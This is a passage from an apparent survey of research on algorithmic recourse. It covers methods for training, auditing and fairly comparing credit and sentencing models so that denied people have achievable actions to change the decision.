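So far, the training methods have treated recourse as something people *could* use. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, assume that they will use it. In *strategic classification*, the lender publishes its model and each applicant changes their features if approval is worth the cost. An applicant with features $x$ moves to

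$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \big[h(x') - c(x, x')\big],$$

where $h$ is $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for denial. Approval is therefore worth 2 units more than denial, and people will pay up to 2 units to get it. That works as a cost budget.

The lender trains its model to be accurate after everyone has moved. Moving doesn't change anyone's label, so the basic setting treats every move as gaming. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy is the lender's only goal, and repayers and defaulters differ only slightly on a single feature. Say the repayers are at 0.1 and the defaulters at $-0.1$, and moving one unit costs 1. A lender that sets its threshold at 2 makes no mistakes, because the repayers will move 1.9 units to qualify while the defaulters won't move 2.1. But moving uses up almost all the value the repayers get from approval, and the defaulters have no recourse.

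To give the lender other options, Levanon and Rosenfeld add a recourse penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_i \sigma\big({-f(x_i)}\big) \cdot \sigma\big({-f(\Delta(x_i))}\big).$$

Here $f$ is a score that is positive for approval, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A person adds a lot to the penalty only if the model denies them both before and after their best response. Because best responses can change abruptly, training uses a smooth approximation to them.

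They tested this on 3,000 of the credit-card records with a linear classifier. Mild penalties greatly increased recourse with little or no loss of accuracy, while stronger ones forced a trade-off between the two. Ustun and colleagues had found something similar on the same records. However, the applicants' responses were simulated, and the set-up seems to let applicants change every feature, including their age, with enough effort. The penalty also doesn't set a target recourse rate, so the lender can only find out the rate by measuring it afterwards.

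### Recourse that survives small errors

Even when an action exists, a minor change in circumstances may make it fail. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) prove that under common assumptions the action requiring the least effort is always fragile. It takes the person exactly to the approval boundary, since going further would take more effort, so an arbitrarily small error in the wrong direction leads to another denial. The invented applicant who needs to save 2,000 more would miss the threshold if her savings were one pound lower than she reported.

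For a linear classifier, the remedy is to choose an action that reaches a higher threshold. Suppose the invented applicant's true features could differ from the recorded ones by a straight-line distance of up to 0.1. With weights of 1 on savings and 2 on credit history, this error can lower her score by at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.22$. She should therefore aim for 12.22 instead of 12, which means saving about 2,224.

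More complicated models may offer no robust action, even if everyone has recourse in the ordinary sense. For example, if a model approves only people with savings of exactly £10,000, everyone who can change their savings freely has recourse, but an error of one pound would lead to rejection.

Choosing a safer action puts the whole burden on the applicant, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also change how the lender trains the model. They add two penalties to the loss:

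$$\mu_1 \max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \epsilon} \big| g(x+d) - g(x) - d \cdot \nabla g(x) \big| \;+\; \mu_2 \, \lVert \nabla_{\text{fixed}} \, g(x) \rVert.$$

The first grows when the score $g$ curves sharply near a person's features, and the second grows when the score depends heavily on features the person can't change. Making $\mu_2$ infinitely large would amount to dropping those features, which often greatly reduces accuracy.

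In tests on five datasets, they looked for actions that would still work despite errors of up to 0.1 standard deviations. In the Adult census data, that is an error of 1.36 years in a person's age. Compared with ordinary training, the penalties increased the share of denied people with a robust action by up to 100%. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, and on three datasets it didn't fall. The changes people needed to make were usually about the same size or smaller.

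They also tested the method of Ross and colleagues, which was very effective at reducing the effort recourse takes but generally worse at making recourse robust. That fits the method's design, which rewards a network for responding strongly to changes in actionable features. A lender that expects people's circumstances to shift while they act may prefer the newer penalties, but these penalties don't set a minimum recourse rate. For neural networks, the search for the worst error can also fail to find it, so an action that looks robust may not be.

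### Learning the explanation along with the model

Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, train a predictor and an explanation generator together. For each person, one part of the network predicts the outcome and another produces a counterfactual explanation, an altered record $x'$ that should get the opposite prediction. The loss has three parts:

- the error in the prediction, $(y - \hat{y})^2$;
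- the failure to reverse it, $\big(\hat{y} - (1 - \hat{y}')\big)^2$, where $\hat{y}'$ is the prediction for the altered record;
- the size of the change, $\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$.

The first two parts can require conflicting changes to the network, so training updates it once for accuracy and then again for the explanations.

Across six datasets, CounterNet's accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of an ordinary network's and was higher on two of the datasets. Its explanations reversed the prediction at least 98.7% of the time. It produced each explanation in under 1.5 milliseconds, while methods that search separately for every person typically took a second or more.

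The 98.7% success rate doesn't measure recourse, because none of the three parts of the loss accounts for which features people can change. Two of the datasets concern survival on the *Titanic* and whether a tumour is malignant, where the people concerned can't act on the explanation at all. Few applicants in the home-equity loan records could act on theirs either, since the average explanation changed about 22 of 23 features, and 17 even after Guo and colleagues removed changes too small to matter.

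### Training on plausible counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues want explanations to lead to records that resemble those of real people with the good outcome. Their method generates counterfactuals throughout training. The loss penalises the model for treating finished counterfactuals differently from real members of the target class, which they should resemble. Unfinished counterfactuals, which are still very close to the original record, serve as adversarial examples, and the model learns to keep its original answer for them. The aim is a model whose decision changes after a substantial, realistic change to the record but not after a trivial edit.

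When the method compares a counterfactual with a real record, it ignores differences in features that the person can't change, so a 25-year-old's counterfactual isn't marked down for having a different age from the record. The researchers prove that, for certain linear models, this makes the classifier rely relatively less on the protected features.

Explanations became more plausible on most of the nine datasets, with average improvements of 16% on one measure and 25% on another. With some features protected, the average cost of a successful counterfactual fell by 18%, but the results varied by dataset. It fell by 66% on one set of credit records and rose by 18% on the credit-card data.

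With protected features, the search found counterfactuals less often, which is worrying for recourse. The average success rate fell from 89% to 83%, with drops from 100% to 74% on the credit-card data and from 99% to 70% on Adult. Altmeyer and colleagues don't consider this a shortcoming, because longer searches can find more counterfactuals and a counterfactual that exists may still be too hard to act on. Both points are fair, and some of the lost counterfactuals may have worked only because of flaws in the model. Still, a lender that adopted this method to expand recourse could end up giving it to fewer people.

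### Which of these are guarantees

A training objective can favour recourse without guaranteeing it for any particular share of people. The table includes Ross and colleagues' method for comparison.

| Method | What it offers | Is it a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, with a calibrated threshold | A stated share of all people are approved or have recourse | Yes, for new applicants |
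| Kanamori and colleagues, single tree | At most a share $\delta$ of people lack recourse within the budget | Yes for the training data; for new applicants, only with a margin based on fresh data |
| Kanamori and colleagues, forest | More recourse among the denied, at lower cost | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | A requested recourse rate among the denied | Yes, for new applicants |
| Levanon and Rosenfeld | More recourse when people respond to the model | No |
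| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | More recourse that survives small errors | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Fast explanations that reverse the prediction | No |
| Altmeyer and colleagues | More plausible explanations, often at lower cost | No |

The guarantees for new applicants come from testing the model on fresh data, which works with any training method. Suppose a lender trains a RACT forest, draws 500 new denied applicants at random and finds an action within the budget for 448 of them, about the rate in the FICO experiment. It can then claim with 95% confidence that at least 87% of denied applicants have recourse. Like the guarantee from a calibrated threshold, this one fails if the applicant population changes or the action set is unrealistic.

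## Audits: how many people trained models leave without recourse

Training a model only for accuracy does not ensure that people have recourse. To measure how many people lack it, an auditor has to prove for each of them that no action they can take would change the model's decision. Kothari and colleagues do this by listing every point in a person's reachable set and checking the model's decision at each one.

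### Listing everything a person can reach

The auditor first writes the action set as constraints that software can enforce. Many concern a single feature, but the harder ones link several:

- In the home-equity loan records, someone who missed a payment within the past year can leave that category only by waiting, which also adds a year to their account history.
- In the German credit records, another year at the same address adds a year to the person's age.
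- Separate yes-or-no features record whether someone uses at least 10%, 20% or 50% of their credit limit. Nobody can use at least 50% without also using at least 20%.

Suppose a 30-year-old applicant has two years of account history. She can wait up to two years, which raises her age and her account history together, and she can open a savings account. The method lists her options in four steps:

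1. Put her present features on the list.
2. Solve an *integer program*, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, to find the smallest permitted action not yet tried.
3. Add the point it leads to, and rule out that action from then on.
4. Repeat until the solver proves that no permitted action is left.

The finished list has six points, because she can wait zero, one or two years, with or without a savings account. If the model approves only people aged 31 or under with at least four years of history, it denies all six, since she will be 32 when she has four years. A search that treated age and history separately could advise her to gain two years of history while staying 30.

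These lists grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method splits the features into groups that don't affect each other. It lists the possible values for each group and combines them. With ten independent features that can each take three values, the solver has to find 30 values instead of 59,049 combinations.

The auditor can start with partial lists and complete them only for people who still seem to have no recourse. The lists don't depend on the model, so a lender can reuse them for every model it considers. The method also works for any kind of model, because it needs only the model's decisions.

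The method requires features with discrete values, so Kothari and colleagues sorted continuous features, such as income, into bands. It also assumes that every action has a known effect, so it can't handle a training course that might or might not raise someone's income.

### How many people have fixed predictions

Kothari and colleagues trained three ordinary models on each of three sets of credit records. One was XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. The table gives the share of denied people with a fixed prediction.

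| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model consistently has the fewest fixed predictions. The random forest has the most on two datasets and almost none on the third. The logistic regression and XGBoost have nearly identical accuracy on every dataset, so this is closer to a comparison of two models than of three. Equally accurate models can give fixed predictions to very different sets of people.

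These shares probably understate how many people lack practical recourse, because the audit doesn't limit how difficult the required changes can be. In the Give Me Some Credit records, for example, someone earning under $3,000 a month counts as able to reach $10,000.

But some of the constraints are too strict. Kothari and colleagues wanted to include only indisputable constraints, but their German credit action set treats the size and length of the loan as fixed, even though an applicant could ask to borrow less. As printed, the rules for Give Me Some Credit also let a person's debt ratio rise above 1 but not fall back below it. Relaxing these constraints might give some people recourse.

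When people disagree about the constraints, Kothari and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with only those that everyone accepts. If a person still has no recourse, the disagreement doesn't affect their result.

### Impossible advice and missed paths

Kothari and colleagues used these results to test two tools that search for actions: the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, which works for linear models, and DiCE, which generates several different counterfactual explanations.

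Both tools sometimes recommended actions that were impossible under the constraints. This happened to between 2.2% and 57.7% of denied people, depending on the tool, dataset and model. The tools also failed to find recourse that existed for up to 21.1% of denied people.

These failures occurred together with the XGBoost model for home-equity loans. Of every 1,000 people the model denied, 777 had recourse. DiCE suggested an action to 573, but 421 of those actions were impossible, so only 152 people got advice they could follow. Of the 427 who got no suggestion, 211 had recourse.

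Recommending an impossible action is more dangerous than missing a possible one because the error is easier to overlook. About 27% of people got an action that changed at least five features at once, and nobody could reliably check all the links between those features by eye. When DiCE misses a possible action, it reports that it found nothing and suggests that the user "perhaps try with different parameters". The lender can then see that the search found nothing, but still can't tell whether the model or the search is at fault.

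Kothari and colleagues also varied the constraints on the logistic regression for home-equity loans to see how far simple rules exaggerate recourse.

| Constraints enforced | Denied people who appear to have recourse |
|---|---|
| Fixed features and whole numbers | 99.9% |
| The same, plus the direction in which features can change | 85.9% |
| The same, plus links between features | 77.8% |

The figure of about 99% quoted earlier comes from the first row, which leaves out the rules about direction, although the paper's main text describes the figure as including them. Adding those rules lowers the apparent rate by 14.0 points, and adding links lowers it by another 8.1. Rules about single features alone identified nearly two-thirds of the people without recourse, so Kothari and colleagues overstate their case when they say that fixed predictions can be detected only under complex constraints.

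### A comparison of 27 search methods

Search tools have multiplied since then. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, June 2026) compared 27 of them on four datasets and four kinds of model, with at most 50 denied people in each test. It counted a search as successful if the model approved the altered record.

On the COMPAS records, 18 of the 22 methods with results for a linear model found recourse for everyone, but only 10 of 25 did for a small neural network. The success rate of Wachter and colleagues' method fell from 100% to 74%, and that of another method, LARR, fell from 100% to zero. Since ten methods found recourse for everyone under the neural network, the other methods' failures are poor evidence that anyone lacked it.

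A high success rate isn't good evidence of recourse either. Under the linear model for credit records, four methods scored 100% while changing all 20 features on average, including sex and age group, which Ahmed and colleagues classify as immutable. Some of the changes may have been tiny, but no applicant could make them all. DiCE also scored 100% on both the COMPAS and credit records, even though most of its suggestions in the home-equity example were impossible.

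These tools may still be useful for suggesting actions if the lender checks every suggestion against the full constraints.

### Finding whole groups without recourse

An audit of past applicants can miss future applicants who will have no recourse, so Lawless and colleagues check whole regions of the feature space. Their method, ReVer, works for linear models. To prove that nobody in a region has recourse, it uses a *Farkas certificate*, a set of multipliers that combines the constraints into a contradiction.

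Return to the invented lender, which approves people whose savings in thousands plus twice their years of credit history reach 12. Suppose that credit history is fixed and savings can rise by at most 1. Take everyone with savings $s$ of at most 4 and credit history $h$ of at most 3 years, and let $a$ be the increase in savings. For anyone in this group to get approved, all of these must hold:

$$s \le 4, \qquad h \le 3, \qquad a \le 1, \qquad s + a + 2h \ge 12.$$

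Doubling the second inequality and adding the first and third gives $s + a + 2h \le 11$, which contradicts the fourth. This proves, without checking each person, that nobody in the group has recourse. The multipliers are 1, 2 and 1 for the limits and 1 for the approval rule. For linear constraints on continuous quantities, such multipliers exist exactly when the constraints can't all hold (Farkas's lemma, 1902).

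ReVer finds the largest confined *box* by searching for the multipliers and the box's limits at the same time. A box is a group defined by a lower and an upper limit on each feature. A single possible person counts as a box, so if the search proves that no confined box exists, everyone in the region has recourse.

Boxes are easy to understand, but describing everyone without recourse can take many of them. In the example, with whole numbers, everyone with $s + 2h \le 10$ has a fixed prediction. No single box covers exactly those people, because the limit on savings depends on credit history. In the experiments, all three datasets had at least 100 confined boxes.

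Lawless and colleagues grouped the possible people in each dataset by their immutable features. One dataset concerns Twitter bots, where fixed predictions may be desirable.

| Dataset | Groups | Everyone has recourse | Nobody has recourse | Some do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 155 | 54.2% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Twitter bots | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |

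Testing only the people in the training records wrongly cleared 37.4% of home-equity groups. Testing 100 randomly generated people per group instead reduced this to 12.3%. ReVer made no such errors and took less than five seconds per group on average.

Many of the people that the simpler audit missed were hypothetical, however. Lawless and colleagues set aside half of the records for testing. Only 1.9% of the home-equity groups were wrongly cleared and contained a real person from the test half with a fixed prediction, compared with 3.1% for Give Me Some Credit. The researchers argue that a deployed model judges far more people than a test set contains, so rare cases will eventually occur. That is a good reason to use their method where possible, but the calculations are still too hard for large tree ensembles.

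### A sentencing tool in Pennsylvania

Region checks need no personal data, so outsiders can audit any linear model whose formula is public. Lawless and colleagues audited Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument this way. The instrument adds points for age, gender and criminal record to estimate the risk of reoffending. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, a score below 5 means low risk, and about 18% of offenders are in this category.

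The researchers held age and gender fixed and let everything else change, including past and current convictions. This tested whether age and gender alone can rule out a low-risk score, not whether people have realistic recourse, since nobody can undo a conviction. Age and gender ruled out a low-risk score for two groups, including men aged 21 to 25, who can't score as low risk even with the best possible record.

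These men seem unable to score below 5 because of how the tool treats gender. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives men one more point than women. ReVer looks for the largest confined group, so it would have included women of the same age if they had also been unable to score below 5. Assuming the final version kept that weight, the lowest possible score at this age is 4 for women and 5 for men.

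Lawless and colleagues suggest that a result like this might prompt a developer to remove features related to age and gender. Removing gender alone wouldn't have helped these men. When the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing considered removing it, the plan was also to lower the cutoff for low risk by one point, so men's categories would have stayed the same. The share of women classed as low risk would have fallen from 30.5% to 17.3%, and women aged 21 to 25 would also have been unable to score as low risk. The Commission kept gender, largely because removing it would have made the tool less accurate for women.

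Missing a low-risk score also has a less direct effect than being refused a loan. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, the judge's form recommends additional information for low-risk and high-risk offenders, but not for those at typical risk. That information can help a court identify candidates for alternative sentences. A young man with an otherwise favourable record could therefore miss a chance at an alternative sentence if he is scored as typical risk, although the judge may still request a report.

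### Using audits to build better models

A lender can audit several models of similar accuracy before deployment and choose the one with the fewest fixed predictions. Kothari and colleagues give the home-equity models as an example. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random repayer above a random defaulter. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.788 on test data and the random forest 0.785, so choosing XGBoost over the random forest would reduce fixed predictions without lowering accuracy.

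The paper reports an 11% difference in fixed predictions between the forest and XGBoost, but its table gives 31.3% and 22.3%, respectively, a gap of 9.0 percentage points. This discrepancy doesn't change the recommendation.

The choice is harder on Give Me Some Credit, where the forest leaves 0.2% of denied people without recourse but has an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.844 for XGBoost. A lender would have to decide whether more recourse justifies the lower AUC. It should also compare how many people each model denies, because the recourse rate among denied people can be misleading on its own.

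Lenders can also consider the share of fixed predictions when they tune a model's settings. This doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. They should then test the chosen version again on new applicants.

If tuning isn't enough, the lender can drop or redefine the features that cause the problem. For example, Ustun and colleagues suggested replacing a record of any past default with one of recent defaults. Descriptions of confined groups help the lender find these features by identifying combinations that shut people out. New features change what people can reach, so the lender then has to rebuild the lists of reachable points.

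### Trained guarantees with simple action sets

Ross and colleagues limited each feature separately when they trained and calibrated their networks. Kanamori and colleagues also checked features separately in their main experiments with forests. Both groups' recourse rates may therefore include people whose only successful actions combine changes that cannot be made together.

The integer program of Ustun and colleagues also ignores links between features, so its results give a rough idea of how large this error could be. The table shows its results for the ordinary logistic regressions.

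| Dataset | Denied people wrongly counted as having recourse | Denied people given impossible advice |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 8.1% | 41.1% |
| German credit | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.0% | 40.7% |

Ignoring the links harmed the advice much more than the estimated recourse rate, because most people who received impossible advice had another path to recourse that the program hadn't chosen. If the same is true of models trained for recourse, their published rates may be only slightly too high.

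The error is likely to be larger after recourse training, though, because that training rewards a model for approving any point that the action set treats as reachable, even if the point is impossible to reach. Ordinary training has no particular tendency to create such impossible paths. For the 30-year-old applicant, the model could satisfy the training objective by approving 30-year-olds with four years of account history. She would count as having recourse even though she could never reach that point, and the objective would then do less to push the model towards creating a path she could take.

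Calibration doesn't correct this, because the statistical margin only covers chance variation in which applicants are sampled. With more applicants, the lender's estimate would be more precise, but it would still measure the wrong quantity.

The lender can correct the guarantee without retraining the model by using reachable sets in the final test. The hypothetical lender found an action for 448 of 500 denied applicants and claimed a recourse rate of at least 87%. If a full check shows that 40 of those 448 have no possible action within the budget, the count falls to 408, and the lender can claim only about 78% with the same confidence.

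The lender could also use the reachable sets during training. In the method of Ross and colleagues, a search through each person's list for the point with the highest score could replace the linear program that picks that person's action. This would enforce whole-number constraints and links between features. Long lists would slow training, but the lender would have to build them only once.

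## Recourse and fairness between groups

A recourse rate counts someone who must save another 1,000 the same as someone who must save another 5,000. A lender can therefore meet its guarantee even if the people who must make the harder changes mostly belong to one sex or race.

### Equal approvals, unequal distances

The invented lender approves anyone whose savings (in thousands) plus twice their years of credit history is at least 12. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and applicants can change only their savings.

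| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 54 |
| Approved, would default | 6 | 6 |
| Denied, would repay | 10 | 10 |
| Denied, would default | 30 | 30 |
| Score of everyone denied | 11 | 7 |
| Extra savings needed | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The lender approves 60% of each group and has the same error rates in both. By the usual measures of fair prediction, it treats the groups equally, but denied members of group B need to save five times as much as those in the other group to be approved.

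If people can save any amount, everyone has recourse, but the groups still differ in cost. With a cost budget of 3,000, everyone denied in group A has recourse and nobody denied in group B does. If everyone has recourse for at most 5,000, the two groups' average costs can't differ by more than 5,000, but that is a loose limit when most people in one group need only 1,000.

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the model makes no mistakes. Incomes in both groups centre on the approval threshold, but they are twice as spread out in one group. The model approves the upper half of each group. Denied people fall short of the threshold by an average of 1.6 units in the group with the wider spread and 0.8 in the other.

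Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs doesn't prevent differences in recourse between groups. Ustun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the German credit records without gender, then compared men and women with the same outcome and similar predicted risk. The difficulty of recourse still differed between them. This can happen because people with the same score may have different features left to improve.

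### A comparison by race

Ross and colleagues checked whether training for recourse widens racial gaps in recourse. On three datasets, they compared the recourse rate among all white people with the rate among all non-white people, for an ordinary network and networks trained with different weights on recourse. They set the thresholds to give a precision of 0.65.

On COMPAS, recourse training did not widen the existing gap. On bail, the ordinary network had no gap and recourse training didn't create one. On Adult, the ordinary network favoured white people, and recourse training narrowed or reversed the gap, depending on the weight.

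Holding precision fixed is sensible because a more lenient threshold could otherwise close the gap by approving nearly everyone. It doesn't help much on the bail data, where about 64% of people have the favourable label, so approving everyone gives a precision of 0.64. A threshold chosen for a precision of 0.65 therefore probably denies few people and leaves little room for a gap.

If a model approved 80% of white applicants and 50% of non-white applicants and gave everyone else recourse, the recourse rate among all applicants would also be 100% for both groups. The rate doesn't measure how difficult recourse is, and "non-white" combines groups whose results may differ. The test is reasonable evidence that recourse training didn't reduce non-white people's overall access to good outcomes, but it can't show that they reach those outcomes as easily as white people do.

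### Equalising the average distance

In *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) devised the first training method aimed at reducing the difference between groups in how hard recourse is. They measure a denied person's recourse as the distance to the nearest point that the model would approve, and a group's recourse as the average distance for its denied members. The method trains the model to make few errors while keeping the two groups' averages close. They want to prevent a lender from offering one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it.

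Comparisons of groups' average distance to the nearest approved point leave out action sets, so a person may not be able to reach that point. Two groups could have equal averages even if many people in both had fixed predictions.

The first version of the method modifies a *support vector machine* (SVM), a classifier whose boundary leaves the widest possible margin between the two classes. Training minimises

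$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda\,|u| + \nu \sum_i \xi_i,$$

where a small first term means a wide margin, $\xi_i$ measures how far person $i$ is on the wrong side of that margin, and $u$ is the gap between the groups' average distances. Only denied people count towards $u$, and the boundary determines who they are, so the method works in rounds:

1. Train an ordinary SVM and record whom it denies.
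2. Train again with the gap penalty, treating that list of people as fixed.
3. Update the list and repeat.

The penalty measures distance in units of the margin, so it can fall without anyone getting closer to approval. Halving all the weights and the threshold doubles the margin and halves the measured gap, but doesn't move the boundary.

Black-box models have no formula for the distance to the decision boundary, so Gupta and colleagues use LIME to fit a linear model to the black-box model's decisions around a chosen point, and take the distance to the linear model's boundary as an estimate. They then retrain the black-box model with less weight on denied people who are far from approval. If the nearest denied person is at distance 1, someone at distance 4 counts a quarter as much. The distant person's label matters less, so the boundary tends to move towards them. The weights don't depend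 on group membership, so they narrow the gap between groups only if one group's denied members are further away.

The table shows how much of the gap the SVM method removed. The groups were men and women for German credit and COMPAS, married people and others for the credit-card data, and people under 35 and older people for Give Me Some Credit.

| Dataset | Linear SVM, training data | Linear SVM, test data | Curved SVM, training data | Curved SVM, test data |
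|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit card | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| COMPAS | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, but most of the improvement did not carry over to new people. The COMPAS sample had 402 features for 1,000 people, which made overfitting easy.

The black-box version removed between 14% and 100% of the gap on test data, and accuracy fell by up to about 7%. In eight of twelve comparisons, it removed more of the gap on the test data than on the training data. For logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit, it removed 100% of the gap on the test data and 20% on the training data. The test sets had only 200 people, so chance probably explains part of this difference.

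Accuracy fell far more when von Kügelgen and colleagues tried the SVM method on synthetic data with a linear pattern, dropping from between 86% and 90% to between 66% and 68%. On synthetic data with a curved pattern, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the gaps in recourse between groups were already small, and one grew from 0.04 to 0.37.

In one simulation from *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) retrained the model as people acted on recourse. The decision boundary gradually rotated until people had to make their features worse to get approved. The gap penalty can't prevent this, because it depends on how far people have to move and not on whether the change is an improvement.

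### What an average leaves out

An average over denied people also does not reflect how many people were denied. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that denies 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another group of the same size. If the average cost is the same, the groups pass the test of Gupta and colleagues, although ten times as many people in the second group need recourse. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore multiply the average cost by the share of the group that the model denies.

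They also propose a measure restricted to people who would have repaid, who have the strongest complaint about a denial:

$$\text{social burden} = \text{average cost for denied repayers} \times (1 - \text{recall}).$$

In the invented example, 10 of the 64 repayers in each group are denied, so the burden is $1 \times 10/64 \approx 0.16$ for group A and $5 \times 10/64 \approx 0.78$ for group B.

Equalising recall doesn't necessarily equalise this burden, or reduce it. On the Adult dataset, a standard method for equalising recall increased the worst-off group's burden in eight of nine comparisons. For men and women, though, the adjusted model had zero recall for both groups, so it approved nobody who deserved approval. This shows the risk of equalising recall by making everyone worse off, but it is weak evidence against more sensible ways of doing so.

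Barrainkua and colleagues' method, MISOB, repeatedly retrains the model, giving more weight to people who would repay but face costly recourse. With 1,000 people in the data and the researchers' usual setting, someone who bears 1% of the total burden counts four times as much as someone who bears none. The method doesn't require data on anyone's group. In one test on the Adult dataset, the burden on the worst-off racial group fell from 4.56 to 3.01, and accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. The gap between racial groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85 because the other groups' burdens fell even more. Barrainkua and colleagues think this outcome is better than an equal but higher burden, which seems right if the lender isn't using the improvement to excuse the remaining gap.

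Average recourse costs also leave out people with no recourse, who have no finite cost to average. In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, Boxer and Neill (2025) trained a model on simulated mortgage data to reduce errors and equalise average costs between men and women. Women's access to recourse was still 30% lower among people who should have been denied and 24% lower among those who should have been approved. The model also wrongly denied 90% of qualified women, compared with 70% of qualified men. Boxer and Neill therefore train for access, cost and fair predictions together, and report improvements in three data settings.

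### Changes that cause other changes

Even with everyone included, equal distance may not mean equal effort. Distance is calculated as if people changed each feature separately, but a higher income usually raises savings too. If people in one group save their extra income and people in another use it to support relatives, the second group has to work harder to cover the same distance.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore measure the minimum cost of recourse in a structural causal model, which includes such side effects. They propose a group criterion, that the average cost should be equal across groups, and an individual criterion, that a person's cost should be the same as it would have been if their group membership, and everything that follows from it, had been different.

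The group criterion can hold while the individual criterion fails for everybody. Suppose half the people in each group have a hidden trait that leads to a high credit score in one group and a low one in the other. A model that approves high scores approves half of each group, and denied people in both groups are equally far from approval, but every denied person would have been approved if they had belonged to the other group.

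On Adult, the researchers compared the cost of recourse for each of 80 denied people with the cost for seven "twins" of different sex, age group or nationality. The largest difference was for an older non-American woman who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. For her older American male twin, it was to get a professional degree while working in the private sector, at a cost of 5.5.

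This gap depends heavily on the units. The costs appear to count one extra hour of work a week the same as one extra level of education, which makes several years of study look easy. Neither path is reasonable for most people, and a sensible cost budget might exclude both. The researchers also had to assume the causal relationships. Still, the example shows that a model can offer different kinds of paths to otherwise comparable people, a difference that an average distance would hide.

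A lender can guarantee the individual criterion by using only features that group membership doesn't influence, provided people in each group can take the same actions with the same effort. On the made-up data, this restriction reduced accuracy from 86–91% to 58–67%. Accuracy stayed high when the model instead used the part of each feature that group membership doesn't explain, but the researchers gave it the true values of those parts, which a real lender would have to estimate.

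Sometimes changing the model is the wrong remedy. In the example with unequally spread incomes, the lender could equalise the average shortfall by lowering the threshold for the more spread-out group, but it would have to approve about 96% of that group when only half qualify. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest subsidies instead. Giving 1.5 units of income to everyone in that group who is more than 1.5 units short reduces the gap from 0.80 to about 0.12 without changing whom the model approves. Whoever funds the subsidy then bears the cost instead of the lender.

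### Effort over time

Bell and colleagues start from *substantive equality of opportunity*, the view that people's prospects should depend on their effort and not on circumstances they didn't choose. They propose comparing how much total effort people in each group make, and how long they take, before they reapply successfully.

One simulation ran 20 rounds of applications for 100 places per round, with two groups that had nearly equal approval rates. In the most unequal setting, the weaker applicants in the disadvantaged group started three standard deviations below the weaker applicants in the other group. When both groups improved at the same rate, successful reapplicants from the disadvantaged group put in 1.64 times as much effort as those from the other group and took about 1.6 rounds longer. When the disadvantaged group improved twice as fast, its successful reapplicants took about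 as long as the other group's but still put in 1.6 times as much effort.

One remedy is to select the best applicants from each group in proportion to its size. When the groups improved at the same rate, this almost eliminated the difference in time between them and reduced the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21. When the disadvantaged group improved faster, the effort ratio rose from 1.61 to 1.67, although Bell and colleagues describe the result as an improvement. The remedy also requires decision-makers to use group membership, which may be unlawful in settings such as US lending.

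The simulation measures effort by how much a person's score improves, so it has part of the problem it is meant to solve. It treats a student who gains five points while working nights as having made the same effort as one who gains five points with a tutor. Real data would help, but Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset that records people acting on recourse.

### Gaps that come from the recourse method

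Recourse can also take more effort for one group than another because of how a lender chooses which actions to recommend. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) reports that Perello and colleagues showed that standard recourse methods may discriminate even when the decision model is unbiased. Perello and colleagues measured the extra effort each group needs when a recommendation must also be plausible and change few features. A group with few approved members in the data could need more, because the nearest plausible record may belong to someone in very different circumstances.

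Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found a similar problem with recommendations designed to survive a model update. The recommendations most likely to survive lead to parts of the data where good outcomes clearly outnumber bad ones, and those parts mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. Across 36 datasets, settings that made recourse more durable usually widened the gap in burden between groups. In some cases the gap kept growing after durability had stopped improving, so a lender could avoid at least that part of the harm without making recourse less durable.

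According to Ganesh and colleagues, Yetukuri and colleagues recommend guiding people towards approved members of their own group. This may produce more realistic paths, but it may also hold people to a higher standard if members of their group had to meet one in the past.

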